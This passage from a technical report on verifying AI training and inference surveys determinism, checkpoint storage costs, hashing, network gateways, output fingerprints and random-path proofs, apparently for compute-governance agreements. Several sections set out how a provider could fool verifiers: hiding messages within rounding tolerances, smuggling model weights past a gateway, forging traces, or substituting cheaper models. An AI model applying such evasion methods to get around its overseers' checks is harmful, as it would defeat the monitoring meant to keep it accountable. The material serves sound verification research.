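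But the test left out tensor parallelism, which most frontier runs use. It splits each matrix multiplication across several chips, which must then add up their partial results at every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found only two deterministic ways to do this with Nvidia's standard communication software, and these reduced bandwidth by 64% and 89%. They say the better method could add 6% to 10% to the time for each step, but they think the real effect would probably be small because chips can send data while they calculate. They haven't tested this in a full training run. They also propose a custom kernel that always adds the results from a server's eight chips in the same order, and they expect it could match the normal speed.

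Better scheduling can recover some of the time lost in attention. In DASH, Qiang and colleagues treat the backward pass as a scheduling problem. Each core works through blocks of the text, and cores delay each other only when several need to add to the same block's gradient at once. One of their schedules starts every core at a different block and moves them forward in step, so that no two cores need the same gradient at the same time. This keeps the order of addition fixed and, in theory, no core has to wait.

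On H800 chips, a version of the H100, these schedules made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast and sped up a complete model layer by about 5% on average. Deterministic attention is still slower than ordinary attention. Even if the largest gain applied where the loss was largest, it would reach only about 79% of the ordinary speed. In one test with texts of 16,384 tokens, communication between cores took so long that the new schedule was slightly slower than the old one.

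A verifier who reruns steps on a smaller cluster must also combine gradients in the same grouping as the original run, which used thousands of chips. In a cluster of 164, each chip does the work of a hundred, and software written for one layout doesn't automatically reproduce the grouping used in another. Detent's outputs, for example, match only when the model is divided among the same number of chips.

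Developers have their own reasons to want determinism. DeepSeek reports that it helps engineers trace faulty hardware and sudden jumps in the loss, and Qiang and colleagues describe it as increasingly standard in the industry. It can also prevent failures in reinforcement learning, where one program generates the model's attempts and another trains on them. If the two programs round differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same attempts. Xin and colleagues used a training recipe known to be unstable, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 in the ordinary run but rose to 0.84 in the bit-exact run, which took 18% more time per token. If a developer already trains this way, verification adds no further overhead for determinism.

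### Exact results without standard kernels

For inference, a prover can avoid the slowdown by recording the conditions. Cankaya ran two common inference programs without any deterministic settings and got identical bits whenever the conditions were the same. The verifier needs to know the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how the prover divided the model among chips, and the batch size at each forward pass. Only the batch size changes between passes, so the running record can be as small as one whole number per pass. Servers that mix prefill and decoding in the same pass must also record each request's stage and text length. The content of the other requests in the batch made no difference in any test.

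The verifier can use different chips. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces every rounding step of an Nvidia GPU. To do this, Cankaya modelled how the matrix units cut off digits and the order in which each kernel adds numbers. Nvidia's chips also approximate functions such as exponentials, so Cankaya recorded the chip's output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4 GB table. For the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, the emulator matched all 71 million intermediate values tested in an attention layer on an A100. It also matched the model's other main type of layer on four kinds of chip, and a complete forward pass on short texts.

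The main failure was on H100s with texts of 100 tokens. Nvidia's library sometimes switches to a proprietary kernel for short texts, and when it did, 37.9% of the values from one operation differed. The emulator covers only Nvidia chips and dense models, although Cankaya expects mixtures of experts would need no new kinds of arithmetic. It does not cover the backward pass, so it can't verify training.

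Emulation is slow, but checking only a random sample keeps the work small. Cankaya considers a check of 3,200 conversations of 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The arithmetic alone would occupy about three large server processors for a day. Cankaya suggests multiplying by at least ten to allow for emulation, which brings the total to about 30 processors. Checking 32,000 conversations of 100,000 tokens each would take thousands of processors for a day. These estimates are based on operation counts, and the emulator has run only much smaller models.

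Training across different kinds of chip needs another approach. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method in which the prover calculates with extra digits and rounds after each operation. Two chips usually disagree only in the extra digits, so rounding removes the difference. But when a result lies close to the midpoint between two allowed values, one chip may round up and the other down, so the prover logs which way it rounded and the verifier copies that choice. The log leaves out results that are very close to an allowed value, because the two chips may land on opposite sides of that value, and copying the direction would then push the verifier to the wrong value.

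With this method, training on three different Nvidia GPUs produced exactly the same weights, both for an image model with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2 with 117 million. Scaling it up would be hard, because if the reference run logged one bit for every number passed between its 126 layers, the log would reach about 4 million terabytes. A prover whose own run was deterministic could avoid most of this storage by recreating the log later, for sampled steps only. The method also slows training, since the experiments calculated in 64 bits to get 32-bit results, and AI chips are much faster at 16-bit arithmetic.

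Using integers would remove the cause of the problem, because integer addition gives the same answer in any order. In *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, Karim (2026) converts a model's weights to integers and replaces functions such as exponentials with lookup tables. With this method, a small language model produced identical output on two incompatible families of processor, and a 106-billion-parameter model produced the same bits on three machines as on one.

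The integer model differs slightly from the original. In a test of 512 positions, the integer version of the small model chose the same next token as the original at 509. Karim claims no gain in speed, and the large model's weights take up 427 GB, at four bytes per parameter instead of the usual two. A verifier could use the system for inference if the provider agreed to serve the integer version, but the system does not train models. H100s can multiply small integers quickly, which might one day make integer training practical, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no frontier model whose pre-training runs entirely on integers.

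### What a tolerance can hide

Accepting small differences doesn't slow the prover down, but the verifier needs much more data, because hashes can't show how close two sets of numbers are. A verifier can check whether two copies of the reference run's weights are identical using a 32-byte hash of each, but it needs all 810 GB of each copy to check whether they are close.

A tolerance also lets a dishonest prover choose whichever passing result suits it. In Cankaya's examples for inference, the prover could send hidden messages through small variations in a model's answers, or process undeclared requests in the same batch as declared ones. Statistical tests can limit, but not eliminate, the information leaked this way.

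The wider a tolerance has to be, the more it hides. Cankaya measured this for a verifier who repeats the work on a different generation of chip. The table compares the effect of a false declaration with the difference caused by the change of chip alone. A value near 1 means the verifier can't tell the two apart.

| What the prover misreports | Processing the prompt | Generating the answer |
|---|---|---|
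| Format of the compressed weights | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Type of attention kernel | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Number of chips sharing each layer | 0.90 | not measured |

A verifier with the wrong chips could still notice that a provider had compressed the weights differently, but would miss extra requests in the batch. With matching chips or an exact emulator, the natural variation disappears, and the verifier can usually detect a false batch size from the output. This can fail because some neighbouring batch sizes give identical results, and with long prompts the batch size can stop affecting the output altogether.

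In training, a prover can sometimes steer the final model while staying within the tolerance at every check, as in Su and colleagues' tests with long intervals. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers forged proof-of-learning records by exploiting the allowance for honest error.

Batch-invariant kernels make answers easy to reproduce, but they also remove the trace that the batch size leaves in the output. Cankaya therefore suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose rounding depends on whatever the verifier wants to check. A verifier worried about undeclared requests might prefer ordinary kernels and a record of batch sizes, which would also avoid the slowdown from batch-invariant kernels.

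## How much must be recorded, and what do hashing, storage and bandwidth cost?

If reruns match bit for bit, a 32-byte hash is enough to commit the prover to the result of a training step. Hashing the weights after each of the reference run's 1.155 million steps would produce only 37 MB of hashes. But a hash is useful only if the prover can still produce the data behind it, either by storing it or by recomputing it exactly, and this accounts for most of the cost.

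### What a training transcript can contain

Reruns require the settings, data and checkpoints. A prover can also record what the model computed inside each step. The table gives sizes for the reference run, assuming four bytes per token and per entry in the data order.

| Record | Size | What a verifier can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Code, settings and random seeds | tiny | Check that the initial weights were really random |
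| Order of the data | 7.6 GB, or nothing if a seed fixes it | Work out which texts belong to each step |
| Training data | 62 TB | Count the tokens and search for banned material |
| Hash of the weights after every step | 37 MB | Find the first step where a rerun differs |
| One copy of the weights | 810 GB | Test the model as it was at that point |
| One copy of the weights and optimiser averages | 4.9 TB | Repeat complete training steps from that point |
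| Merkle roots of six tensors per layer, every step | 28 GB | Check one layer of one step |
| The same tensors in full | 264 million TB | Check one layer without rerunning the step |

Seeds also prevent a prover from evading a limit on computing by reporting one long run as several short ones, each "initialised" with the previous run's final weights. Shavit proposes requiring every run to generate its initial weights from a short seed with a known random-number generator.

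The last two rows are about activations, the numbers a model calculates as text passes through its layers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a complete scheme for verifying training in which the prover commits to six tensors (blocks of numbers) in each layer: the layer's input and output, the three inputs to attention, and attention's output. For 2,048 tokens, these tensors total 275 MB per layer, or 35 GB across all 126 layers.

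A full-size step of the reference run processes 16 million tokens, so its six tensors per layer would fill about 270 TB. At the price Cankaya and colleagues use, €500 for a 28 TB hard drive, drives for the whole run's tensors would cost about €4.7 billion, roughly 47 times the cost of the training. Keeping activations is realistic only for small jobs, and even there AFTUNE needed up to 304 GB for 2,048 training samples.

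Merkle roots avoid this expense. When the verifier picks a layer, the prover reruns the training step, and the verifier checks the recomputed tensors against the roots recorded during training. The prover can rerun the step only if it still has the weights from just before it, or can rebuild them.

### Storing more or recomputing more

Large training runs already save checkpoints routinely, as Choi and colleagues point out, so verification requires saving them more often and keeping them longer. Jia and colleagues calculate the storage by multiplying the number of checkpoints by the size of one copy of the weights. For the reference run, saving the weights at 100 steps takes 81 TB, and saving them at every step takes 936 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 TB).

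Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest storing the weights from the last 100 steps in a rolling window. They estimate that this would cost about $50,000 a year, which is negligible for a $100 million run. But at six seconds a step, the window covers only ten minutes of training. The verifier can sample the whole run afterwards only if the prover has kept everything or can rebuild old states from occasional checkpoints.

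The 81 TB and 936 petabytes leave out the optimiser's running averages, which a rerun of a full step also needs. With these included, storing 100 steps takes 486 TB, and storing every step of the run takes 5,600 petabytes. The hard drives for the full run would cost about €100 million, as much as the training itself.

Saving checkpoints less often lowers storage costs, but the prover then has to recompute more. If the verifier draws 3,200 steps at random, it will catch a forgery of 0.1% of steps about 96% of the time. To check each drawn step, the prover must retrain from the last checkpoint before it.

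| Full checkpoint every | Storage | Hard drives | Share of the run repeated | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 5.6 petabytes | €100,000 | 66% | $66 million |
| 100 steps | 56 petabytes | €1 million | 13% | $13 million |
| 10 steps | 560 petabytes | €10 million | 1.5% | $1.5 million |
| 1 step | 5,600 petabytes | €100 million | 0.28% | $280,000 |

The total cost of drives and computing is lowest with a checkpoint about every 27 steps, when each costs a little under 4 million, counting a euro as a dollar. Saving a full checkpoint also takes 2.4 seconds at the 2 TB a second that the reference run's storage could sustain. If the whole cluster waited each time, a checkpoint every 27 steps would slow the run by about 1.8%. Writing checkpoints in the background would avoid most of that delay.

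The prover can rebuild the training state on its own chips, instead of on the trusted cluster, if it has published a hash of the full state after every step. The trusted cluster then checks the rebuilt state against the hash and repeats only the drawn step. The total computing is the same, but the trusted cluster's share falls to 0.28% of the run. This works only if training is bit-exact.

If the verifier's chips are a different model from the prover's, the prover must also keep a log of how it rounded. Srivastava and colleagues packed five rounding decisions into each byte, which reduced the log for one step of GPT-2 to about 20 MB, more than 140 times smaller than the 2.78 GB they give for storing weights. But their steps processed only 512 tokens, and the log grows with the number of tokens while the weights stay the same size. With the reference run's 16 million tokens per step, even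 GPT-2's log would exceed 500 GB a step. Their prototype also made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long.

The storage prices in the table are for bare hard drives, without servers, electricity or spare copies. The $50,000 a year for the rolling window is about $620 per terabyte, roughly 35 times the price of a bare drive. At that price, keeping all the checkpoints would cost about $3.5 million a year, even with only one every 1,000 steps. But only recent checkpoints need fast storage, so a prover could move older ones to cheap drives.

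The cost also depends on how many runs the prover must document and how long it must keep the records. Shavit's scheme requires transcripts for every run on the sampled chips, however small, because the verifier can't tell from a fragment of weights found on a chip whether it came from a large run or a small one. The prover keeps each transcript until the verifier has inspected it.

The prover could delete checkpoints sooner if the verifier inspected them sooner. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking published deep-learning results, the prover commits to one epoch (a full pass through the training data) at a time instead of keeping every checkpoint until the end. This reduced peak storage by a factor of 5 to 17, but the models had at most about 500,000 parameters. Frontier pre-training would need some other unit, such as a day, because it makes few passes through its data. Once the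 prover has deleted a period's checkpoints, a verifier who becomes suspicious later has to pay to have them rebuilt.

Moving the data also takes time. A full checkpoint takes about 65 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit line, so sending the states for 3,200 separate steps would take 144 days, or two weeks over a 100-gigabit line. It would be easier to put the trusted cluster next to the prover's data centre, where it could use the same kind of fast internal network.

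### Hashing while training continues

A GPU can hash tensors in a second stream of work while it continues training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that reading the tensors from memory slows training by 0.2%. A simple kernel that combines the data in two passes adds 1.6% to 3.3%, because it competes with training for the chip's cores. They estimate that an optimised kernel would add 0.5% to 1.5%, which would cost $500,000 to $1.5 million for the reference run.

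Their calculation covers the 35 GB of tensors from 2,048 tokens. Hashing these at 80 to 120 GB a second takes 0.3 to 0.45 seconds, and they assume a training step of about one second. The reference run processes many more tokens per step, but spreads them across 16,384 chips. Each chip would have to hash about 16.5 GB per six-second step, which takes 0.14 to 0.21 seconds. Even if training stopped during the hashing, the run would slow by only 2.3% to 3.5%, so an overhead of about 1% is plausible when hashing and training overlap.

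Hashing the full training state after every step would add only about three milliseconds per step if the state were divided evenly among the chips, at 0.3 GB each.

Hashing speed is the uncertain part of these estimates, and it depends on the hash function. SHA-256 shifts and combines individual bits, which ordinary chips do quickly. Cryptographic proofs, however, express a computation as a list of equations called constraints, usually in whole-number arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime. Bit operations need many constraints in that form. One basic SHA-256 operation takes about 7,500, compared with about 75 for Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs.

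Poseidon is slow outside a proof because ordinary chips have no built-in circuits for its prime-number arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that network cards and reprogrammable chips hash less than 1 GB a second with it. They give a figure around a hundred times higher for hashing on a GPU, but say the overhead still needs testing on H100s with realistic training. If the verifier will only rerun steps and never ask for a cryptographic proof, the prover can use SHA-256 throughout.

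The prover could also move the hashing to network cards that have their own processors. Each chip in the reference run produces an average of 2.8 GB of these tensors a second. Nvidia's BlueField-3 card can hash about 10 GB a second with SHA-256, which is enough for three chips. With Poseidon, it could not keep up with one chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore use Poseidon for tensors on the GPU and SHA-256 for network traffic.

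The number of constraints in a proof also depends on how the prover divides the data. If the prover records a 1 GB network transfer with a single SHA-256 hash, proving that one number was part of it requires rehashing the whole gigabyte, which takes about 100 billion constraints. With a Merkle tree of 64 KB pieces, the proof needs only 7.6 million.

Shavit's on-chip snapshots cause a different kind of delay, because each chip must stop to save its memory. If each chip does this about once every ten days, one of the 16,384 chips stops every 53 seconds on average. Hashing a full 80 GB of memory takes 0.7 to 1 second at the speeds above, so if all the other chips had to wait, hashing alone would slow the run by 1.3% to 1.9%. Less frequent snapshots would reduce this delay, but inspectors would then have to check more chips.

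### Tapping the links between chips

All the records described so far come from the prover's own software. A network tap copies the data passing through a cable, which gives the verifier separate evidence of what the chips exchanged. Baker and colleagues estimate that a tap on a server's network connection would have to handle about 100 GB a second, and one on an individual chip's links about 1 TB a second or more. At these rates, a tap would fill a terabyte of storage in roughly 0.1 to 10 seconds.

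The reference run's chips would fill 2,048 eight-chip servers. If each server's connection ran at 100 GB a second throughout, the taps would collect about 1.2 billion TB in 67 days, and the hard drives to store it would cost some €21 billion. The real traffic would be lower but still far too much to store in full, so the taps have to keep random samples or hash the data as it passes.

Hashing at that speed needs special hardware. A 100 GB/s link would need ten BlueField-3 cards, or three of their successor if it reaches the expected 40 GB/s. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a dedicated reprogrammable chip could handle more than 100 GB/s, but that is a design target. Tapping the chips themselves would be even harder, because the memory sits in the same package as the processor and Nvidia's links between chips are proprietary.

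The prover must later reproduce the exact bytes that the tap captured. Nvidia's communication software has no fixed public format for those bytes and arranges them differently depending on its settings. Encryption between chips would also hide the contents unless the prover kept the keys. Even if the samples are readable, showing that the recorded traffic came only from the declared program is an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

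### Hashing everything that enters or leaves

Much less data crosses the boundary of a data centre than moves inside it. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a "Secure Gateway Device" on every connection to the outside world. The device hashes all traffic in both directions and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier can later pick a hash and require the prover to send the original data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same traffic.

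The gateway also has to stop the prover from hiding messages in the way it sends data. It replaces packet header fields that the prover could otherwise choose, such as port numbers, with random values that both sides help generate, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule. Optical splitters let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither has to trust a processor that the other controls. For example, the prover can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier.

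To estimate storage, Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens a second. In the worst case, the service sends every token in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting, which makes 40 GB of outgoing traffic a second. Over a year, the verifier would store 200 petabytes of hashes and the prover 1,260 petabytes of original data. The prover's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

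These amounts could be far smaller. Hashing 100 packets together would reduce the verifier's 200 petabytes to two. Storing each token in four bytes and recreating the formatting when needed would reduce the prover's 1,260 petabytes to about 25. Baker and colleagues assume that the data is stored compactly and kept for only a month, which brings the cost to around 0.01% of the cost of inference. They also suggest the verifier could choose from the hashes at random, so that the prover has to keep only the chosen records, which would also help with customers' privacy.

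Hashing packets in groups also protects the prover's secrets. If each hash covered one token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possible tokens and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialised chip could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month, so they recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together.

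Hashing is cheap, since twelve hashing circuits can process 51 GB a second using about 13% of a reprogrammable chip that costs around $4,000. The complete gateway has only been designed and simulated in software, where it ran at 39 megabits a second. However, others have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits a second.

The larger weakness is in the model's answers, where a prover can hide information if the verifier tolerates small differences on replay. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token can be hidden this way. At that rate, a prover with 200,000 GPUs could smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. Exact replay would prevent most of this.

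If the same 100,000 GPUs sat in 12,500 servers with 100 GB/s connections, the links between servers could carry about 30,000 times as much data as the gateway. The gateway is affordable because it carries so much less data. It is designed to catch the results of undeclared work as they leave, but it could miss the work itself. From outside, the whole reference run could look like 62 TB of text going in and 810 GB of weights coming out.

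## How cheaply can a model's outputs be checked without a full proof?

Checking a finished answer takes less chip time than writing it. During decoding, the chip has to read the weights from memory again for every token. A verifier who already has the whole answer can run it through the model with the prompt, as in prefill, and get the scores for every position in one pass. The arithmetic is almost the same, but the chip spends less time waiting for memory. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the throughput at three to five times that of decoding. A verifier who checks 1% of all answers therefore adds about 0.2% to 0.3% to the chip time used for inference.

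The gain in elapsed time can be larger, because the verifier doesn't have to generate tokens one at a time. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a reasoning model trained partly on untrusted computers around the world, reports checks up to 100 times faster than generation. The project can also check only random batches and penalize failures.

The verifier still needs something to compare with its own pass. Text alone is weak evidence of which model produced it. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested a classifier trained on 90,000 prompts to distinguish a 13-billion-parameter model's answers from those of six smaller models. It rejected 36% of the genuine answers and accepted 59% of the substitutes. Hashes of the model's internal values would work only if the rerun matched the original bit for bit, so most of the methods in this section accept small differences.

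### Fingerprints of hidden states

For each token, a model's last layer produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, which the model uses to calculate scores for the next token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 entries and takes up 8 KB. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to about 8 bytes per token by keeping only the 128 largest values from every 32nd token. It keeps the largest values because they change little when a chip adds numbers in a different order. Small values often come from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, so rounding can change them completely.

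The prover encodes the 128 positions and values as a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, using whole-number arithmetic. It stores the polynomial's coefficients, which take 258 bytes together with one extra number needed for decoding. This adds 0.26 milliseconds per token. The verifier runs the text through the model, finds the 128 largest values, and evaluates the polynomial at their positions to get the values the prover recorded. It rejects the answer if more than 38 of the values differ in their power of two, or if the remaining digits differ too much. For a 13-billion-parameter model, a check took 81 milliseconds.

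In the tests, honest runs on different chips and attention kernels produced at most 28 mismatches. A hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and a different model at least 125, so TOPLOC made no errors. For the service with 100,000 GPUs in the gateway example, a year of these fingerprints would take up 50 petabytes of storage, about €900,000 worth of hard drives.

TOPLOC has trouble detecting smaller changes, such as slight fine-tuning, minor edits to the prompt, or 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic. A customer might also search for unusual prompts that make an honest provider fail the check. Its main weakness is that it shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the model generated it. A provider can generate the answer with a small model, run the large model over it once, and submit valid fingerprints. That one pass costs a fifth to a third as much as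 generating the answer with the large model, so the provider could save more than half the cost if the small model is cheap enough.

*VeriLLM* (2025) tries to close this gap by also checking, at sampled positions, whether the large model would have chosen the same tokens. *TensorCommitments* (2026) tests another way to evade such fingerprints, in which an attacker changes the answer but keeps the largest values in the final layer almost the same.

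SVIP does not require the verifier to run the large model. A trusted platform trains small networks to perform an artificial task that they can perform only with the hidden states of one particular model. It then gives the user a secret and the provider an encoded version of it. The provider runs the requested model on the prompt, passes the hidden states and the encoded secret through one of the small networks, and returns 1,024 numbers, about 4 KB. The user's software predicts the answer to the task from these numbers, computes the correct answer from the prompt and the secret, and accepts the result if the two are close.

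For a 13-billion-parameter model, SVIP's check takes the provider 1.7 milliseconds and the user 5.6 milliseconds. In tests on five models, SVIP wrongly flagged an honest provider on 3.0% to 4.4% of prompts and accepted a smaller model on at most 2.4%. Combining the results of 30 prompts reduces both error rates to below one in 100,000.

Those rates depend on the secret. Without one, an attacker could calculate numbers that pass without running any language model, and succeeded 99.9% of the time. Even with a secret, an attacker can train an adapter that makes a small model's hidden states resemble the large model's. Sun and colleagues found that the attacker needed at least 400 prompts under the same secret to succeed half the time. The platform therefore has to change the secret every 400 to 600 prompts and retrain the networks after 200,000 secrets. Retraining takes under an hour and a half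 on one GPU. SVIP also examines only the prompt's hidden states, so a provider could run the right model on the prompt and write the answer with a cheaper one.

### Checking the choice of each token

To establish that a model wrote an answer, the verifier has to check how the software picked each token. Many serving programs add a random number to every candidate's score and choose the highest total:

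total = score + temperature × random number

The temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. The random numbers come from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them and see which token should have been chosen. Token-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' version of this check, subtracts the total of the token in the answer from the verifier's highest total. If the highest total is 12.40 and the token in the answer has 12.38, the gap of 0.02 is probably due to rounding, but a gap of 3 would be suspicious. Token-DiFR caps very large gaps, averages the results over many tokens, and compares the average with those from honest runs.

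Honest provers and verifiers agreed on more than 98% of tokens. The method adds no computation for the prover, who only has to use an agreed seed and keep the text. But the verifier needs many tokens to detect a slightly altered model, because it usually picks the same tokens as the original.

Activation-DiFR, a companion method, needs far fewer tokens because it compares hidden states. Both sides multiply the hidden state by the same random matrix, which shrinks thousands of numbers to a handful while roughly preserving the distances between hidden states. The table shows about how many tokens each method needed to tell faulty runs from honest ones almost perfectly, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

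| Fault | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 300 | 2 to 4 |
| Stored attention data compressed to 8 bits | 1,000 to 5,000 | 4 to 20 |
| Wrong random seed | 100 to 500 | cannot detect |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | a few thousand | cannot detect |

When both sides used the same type of chip, Activation-DiFR needed less than 0.4 bytes per token to detect the 8-bit compression, half as much as TOPLOC needed for the same accuracy. In the hardest case, with a 30-billion-parameter model running on A100s and a verifier using H200s, it needed about 7 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32. Neither method can be used to identify which model generated the text, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both of their methods where the stakes are high.

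Without the seed, a verifier can only check whether the text is about as probable as the declared model's text usually is. A provider can defeat that test by compressing the model and then adjusting the temperature until the average probability matches the declared model's. In the experiments, the test then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the compression.

Different hardware also weakens Token-DiFR. When the honest runs of the 30-billion-parameter model included both A100s and H200s, their normal variation hid the change in sampling temperature. Matching the chips and software solved this, as did giving more weight to rare large gaps. Software can matter as much as hardware. Switching from one common program to another made about as much difference as the 8-bit compression did, so somebody has to decide which changes a provider can make and still count as running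 the declared model.

The verifier also needs the weights, so outsiders can't use these methods on a closed model. A frontier developer could check its own service or let a trusted cluster run the check. Because Token-DiFR averages over thousands of tokens, it can usually verify only a batch of answers, not each one. Karvonen and colleagues have not tested it on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them.

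### Opening a random path through the model

A verifier who cannot run the model can check a tiny part of the calculation instead. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with Merkle trees. It treats the model as layers of neurons, each holding one number called its activation. To calculate this number, a neuron multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds the results and applies a simple function. The list of all activations is called the trace.

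The protocol works as follows:

1. Before any queries, someone the verifier trusts publishes a commitment to the correct weights.
2. The prover runs the model on a query, then sends the output and a commitment to the whole trace.
3. The verifier replies with a random number, which selects one neuron in the output layer, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
4. For every neuron on this path, the prover reveals its activation, all the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them, with the hashes that tie these values to the two commitments.
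5. The verifier checks the hashes and recalculates each neuron on the path. It accepts the output only if every result matches.

The path has to run through the whole model because differences between two models mostly appear in the later layers. A verifier who checked one neuron at random could easily pick one in an early layer and find nothing wrong. The path also ends at the input, which the verifier already knows and the prover can't change.

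The table shows that the protocol makes very large savings on Llama-2-7B compared with zkLLM, which produces a full cryptographic proof. Anchuri and colleagues timed both on the same computer but took zkLLM's proof size from the zkLLM paper.

| | Random path | Full proof (zkLLM) |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's extra time | 5.8 ms to commit | 388.3 s |
| Verifier's time | 12.4 ms | 2.36 s |
| Size of proof | about 3.4 MB | 183 KB |
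| Part of the calculation checked | one path | all of it |

Committing is about 67,000 times faster than producing the full proof, and revealing each item takes microseconds. The path proof is 19 times larger than the full proof, and about half of it consists of weights and their hashes. If its size grows with the number and width of the layers, a path proof for Llama 3.1 405B would be about 54 MB. The prover must also keep the trace or be able to rebuild it. For that model, the six tensors per layer discussed earlier come to about 17 MB per token, or 17 GB for a 1,000-token answer.

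The guarantee assumes trace separation, meaning that if two models give very different outputs for the same input, their activations also differ in many places. It also requires that a random path will usually hit one of those differences. The chance that a substitute model passes is then at most the chance that trace separation fails plus the chance that the path misses the differences.

Nobody has proved that real models meet these conditions, so Anchuri and colleagues tested the conditions experimentally. They compared two image classifiers, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels, along 176,100 paths on pictures of dogs. The smallest average gap on any path was 0.07, whereas an honest run would show almost none. They then compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weights differ by only about 5%. On 25 short texts, the average gap rose from 0.013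 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

The researchers also tried to forge traces. In one attack, they searched for activations that would produce the desired output, using the same kind of optimisation that trains models. Across about 3.5 million paths through these forgeries, the gap was never below 0.37. A subtler attack swapped the scores of the most and least likely tokens and adjusted the activations to fit. This reduced the smallest gap to 0.031, which is still detectable but leaves much less room for rounding errors. On a tiny test network, a loose tolerance of 0.1 would have let through 73% of the forgeries made by working backwards from the output, while a tolerance of 0.0001 stopped them all.

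A cleverer forger could put the whole inconsistency into one neuron. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that neuron, so the verifier would need about 19,000 paths to catch the forgery 99% of the time. At 3.4 MB each, those paths would take up to 64 GB, while sending the verifier the model's weights would take less than a quarter of that. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against such arbitrary forgeries in language models as an open problem.

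Another version, for two competing servers, works like the dispute procedure for training and halves the trace in each round. The trace in the timing test has about 50 million numbers, so this would take about 26 rounds.

The basic protocol reveals some weights and activations with every check, which a developer with a secret model would not accept. Anchuri and colleagues suggest proving only the selected path in zero knowledge, which should take much less computation than proving the whole calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also proves random samples, layer by layer, for models of up to 70 billion parameters, and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proves randomly sampled matrix products without revealing the weights.

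### Hiding the test from the prover

If the prover can't read the prompt, the verifier can mix in test questions that the prover can't recognise. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) builds on existing methods that let a provider run a model on data it can't see. One such method splits the data between two servers so that neither can read it alone.

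The user inserts three extra tokens at random positions in the prompt and sets the attention rules so that these tokens don't affect the real text. A trusted party has calculated the correct scores for many such triples in advance, and the user compares the returned scores with that list. In tests, runs of the unmodified model differed from the list by at most 10.9 in total. Even a model changed by a single step of fine-tuning differed by at least 471, so this test can catch a change that TOPLOC might miss.

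But a provider can skip one token at random. With 128 real tokens and three test tokens, the omission goes undetected 98% of the time. In a second protocol, the user also mixes one of 100 possible noise patterns into the real tokens. A small trained network then identifies the pattern from the returned hidden states. A provider who skips a token has at most a 1% chance of guessing its pattern.

The network identifies the pattern correctly about 99% of the time, which may not be enough. If that rate applied to each token independently, an honest answer for 128 tokens would contain at least one error 72% of the time. The user would have to tolerate a few errors, and a dishonest provider could exploit that tolerance.

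The three test tokens add little work, but the privacy method is slow. On Llama-2-7B, generating one token took 22.1 seconds, compared with 369.7 seconds for zkLLM on the same type of chip. Generating 100 tokens took 38 minutes, compared with 10 hours for zkLLM. Verification therefore adds little work only for someone who already wants private inference. Pal and colleagues also note that zkLLM's guarantee holds however the prover behaves, while theirs fails if the two servers share their data. A state that owns both servers could easily combine that data.

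### Mistakes, cost-cutting and determined cheating

Statistical checks work best against honest mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that stopped its software from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. They also cite companies serving the Kimi K2 model whose results were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference version. Such faults affect many answers, so a sample of 10,000 tokens would often reveal them. The check would cost a few cents at typical prices of a few dollars per million tokens.

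A provider who cheats to save money is harder to catch, but forging a convincing trace only makes sense if it costs less than running the right model. The provider also has to cheat often to save much, which gives random checks many chances to detect the cheating, and a fine or lost contract can outweigh the savings.

A state may be willing to spend far more on cheating than it saves, and may need to alter only a few answers, which a random sample would probably miss. Repeating a statistical check doesn't necessarily help. SVIP's error rate falls quickly over 30 prompts because a known type of substitute fails most of them, but more prompts wouldn't expose an attack that passes every time. The published error rates cover only the attacks that researchers have tried, and a state can look for new ones in secret.

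A cryptographic proof protects against every strategy available to a prover with realistic computing power, so its designer doesn't have to predict how the prover will cheat. The random-path protocol has this kind of protection only for its commitments, which prevent the prover from changing the trace after seeing the path. The conclusion that the rest of the trace is honest depends on the experiments.

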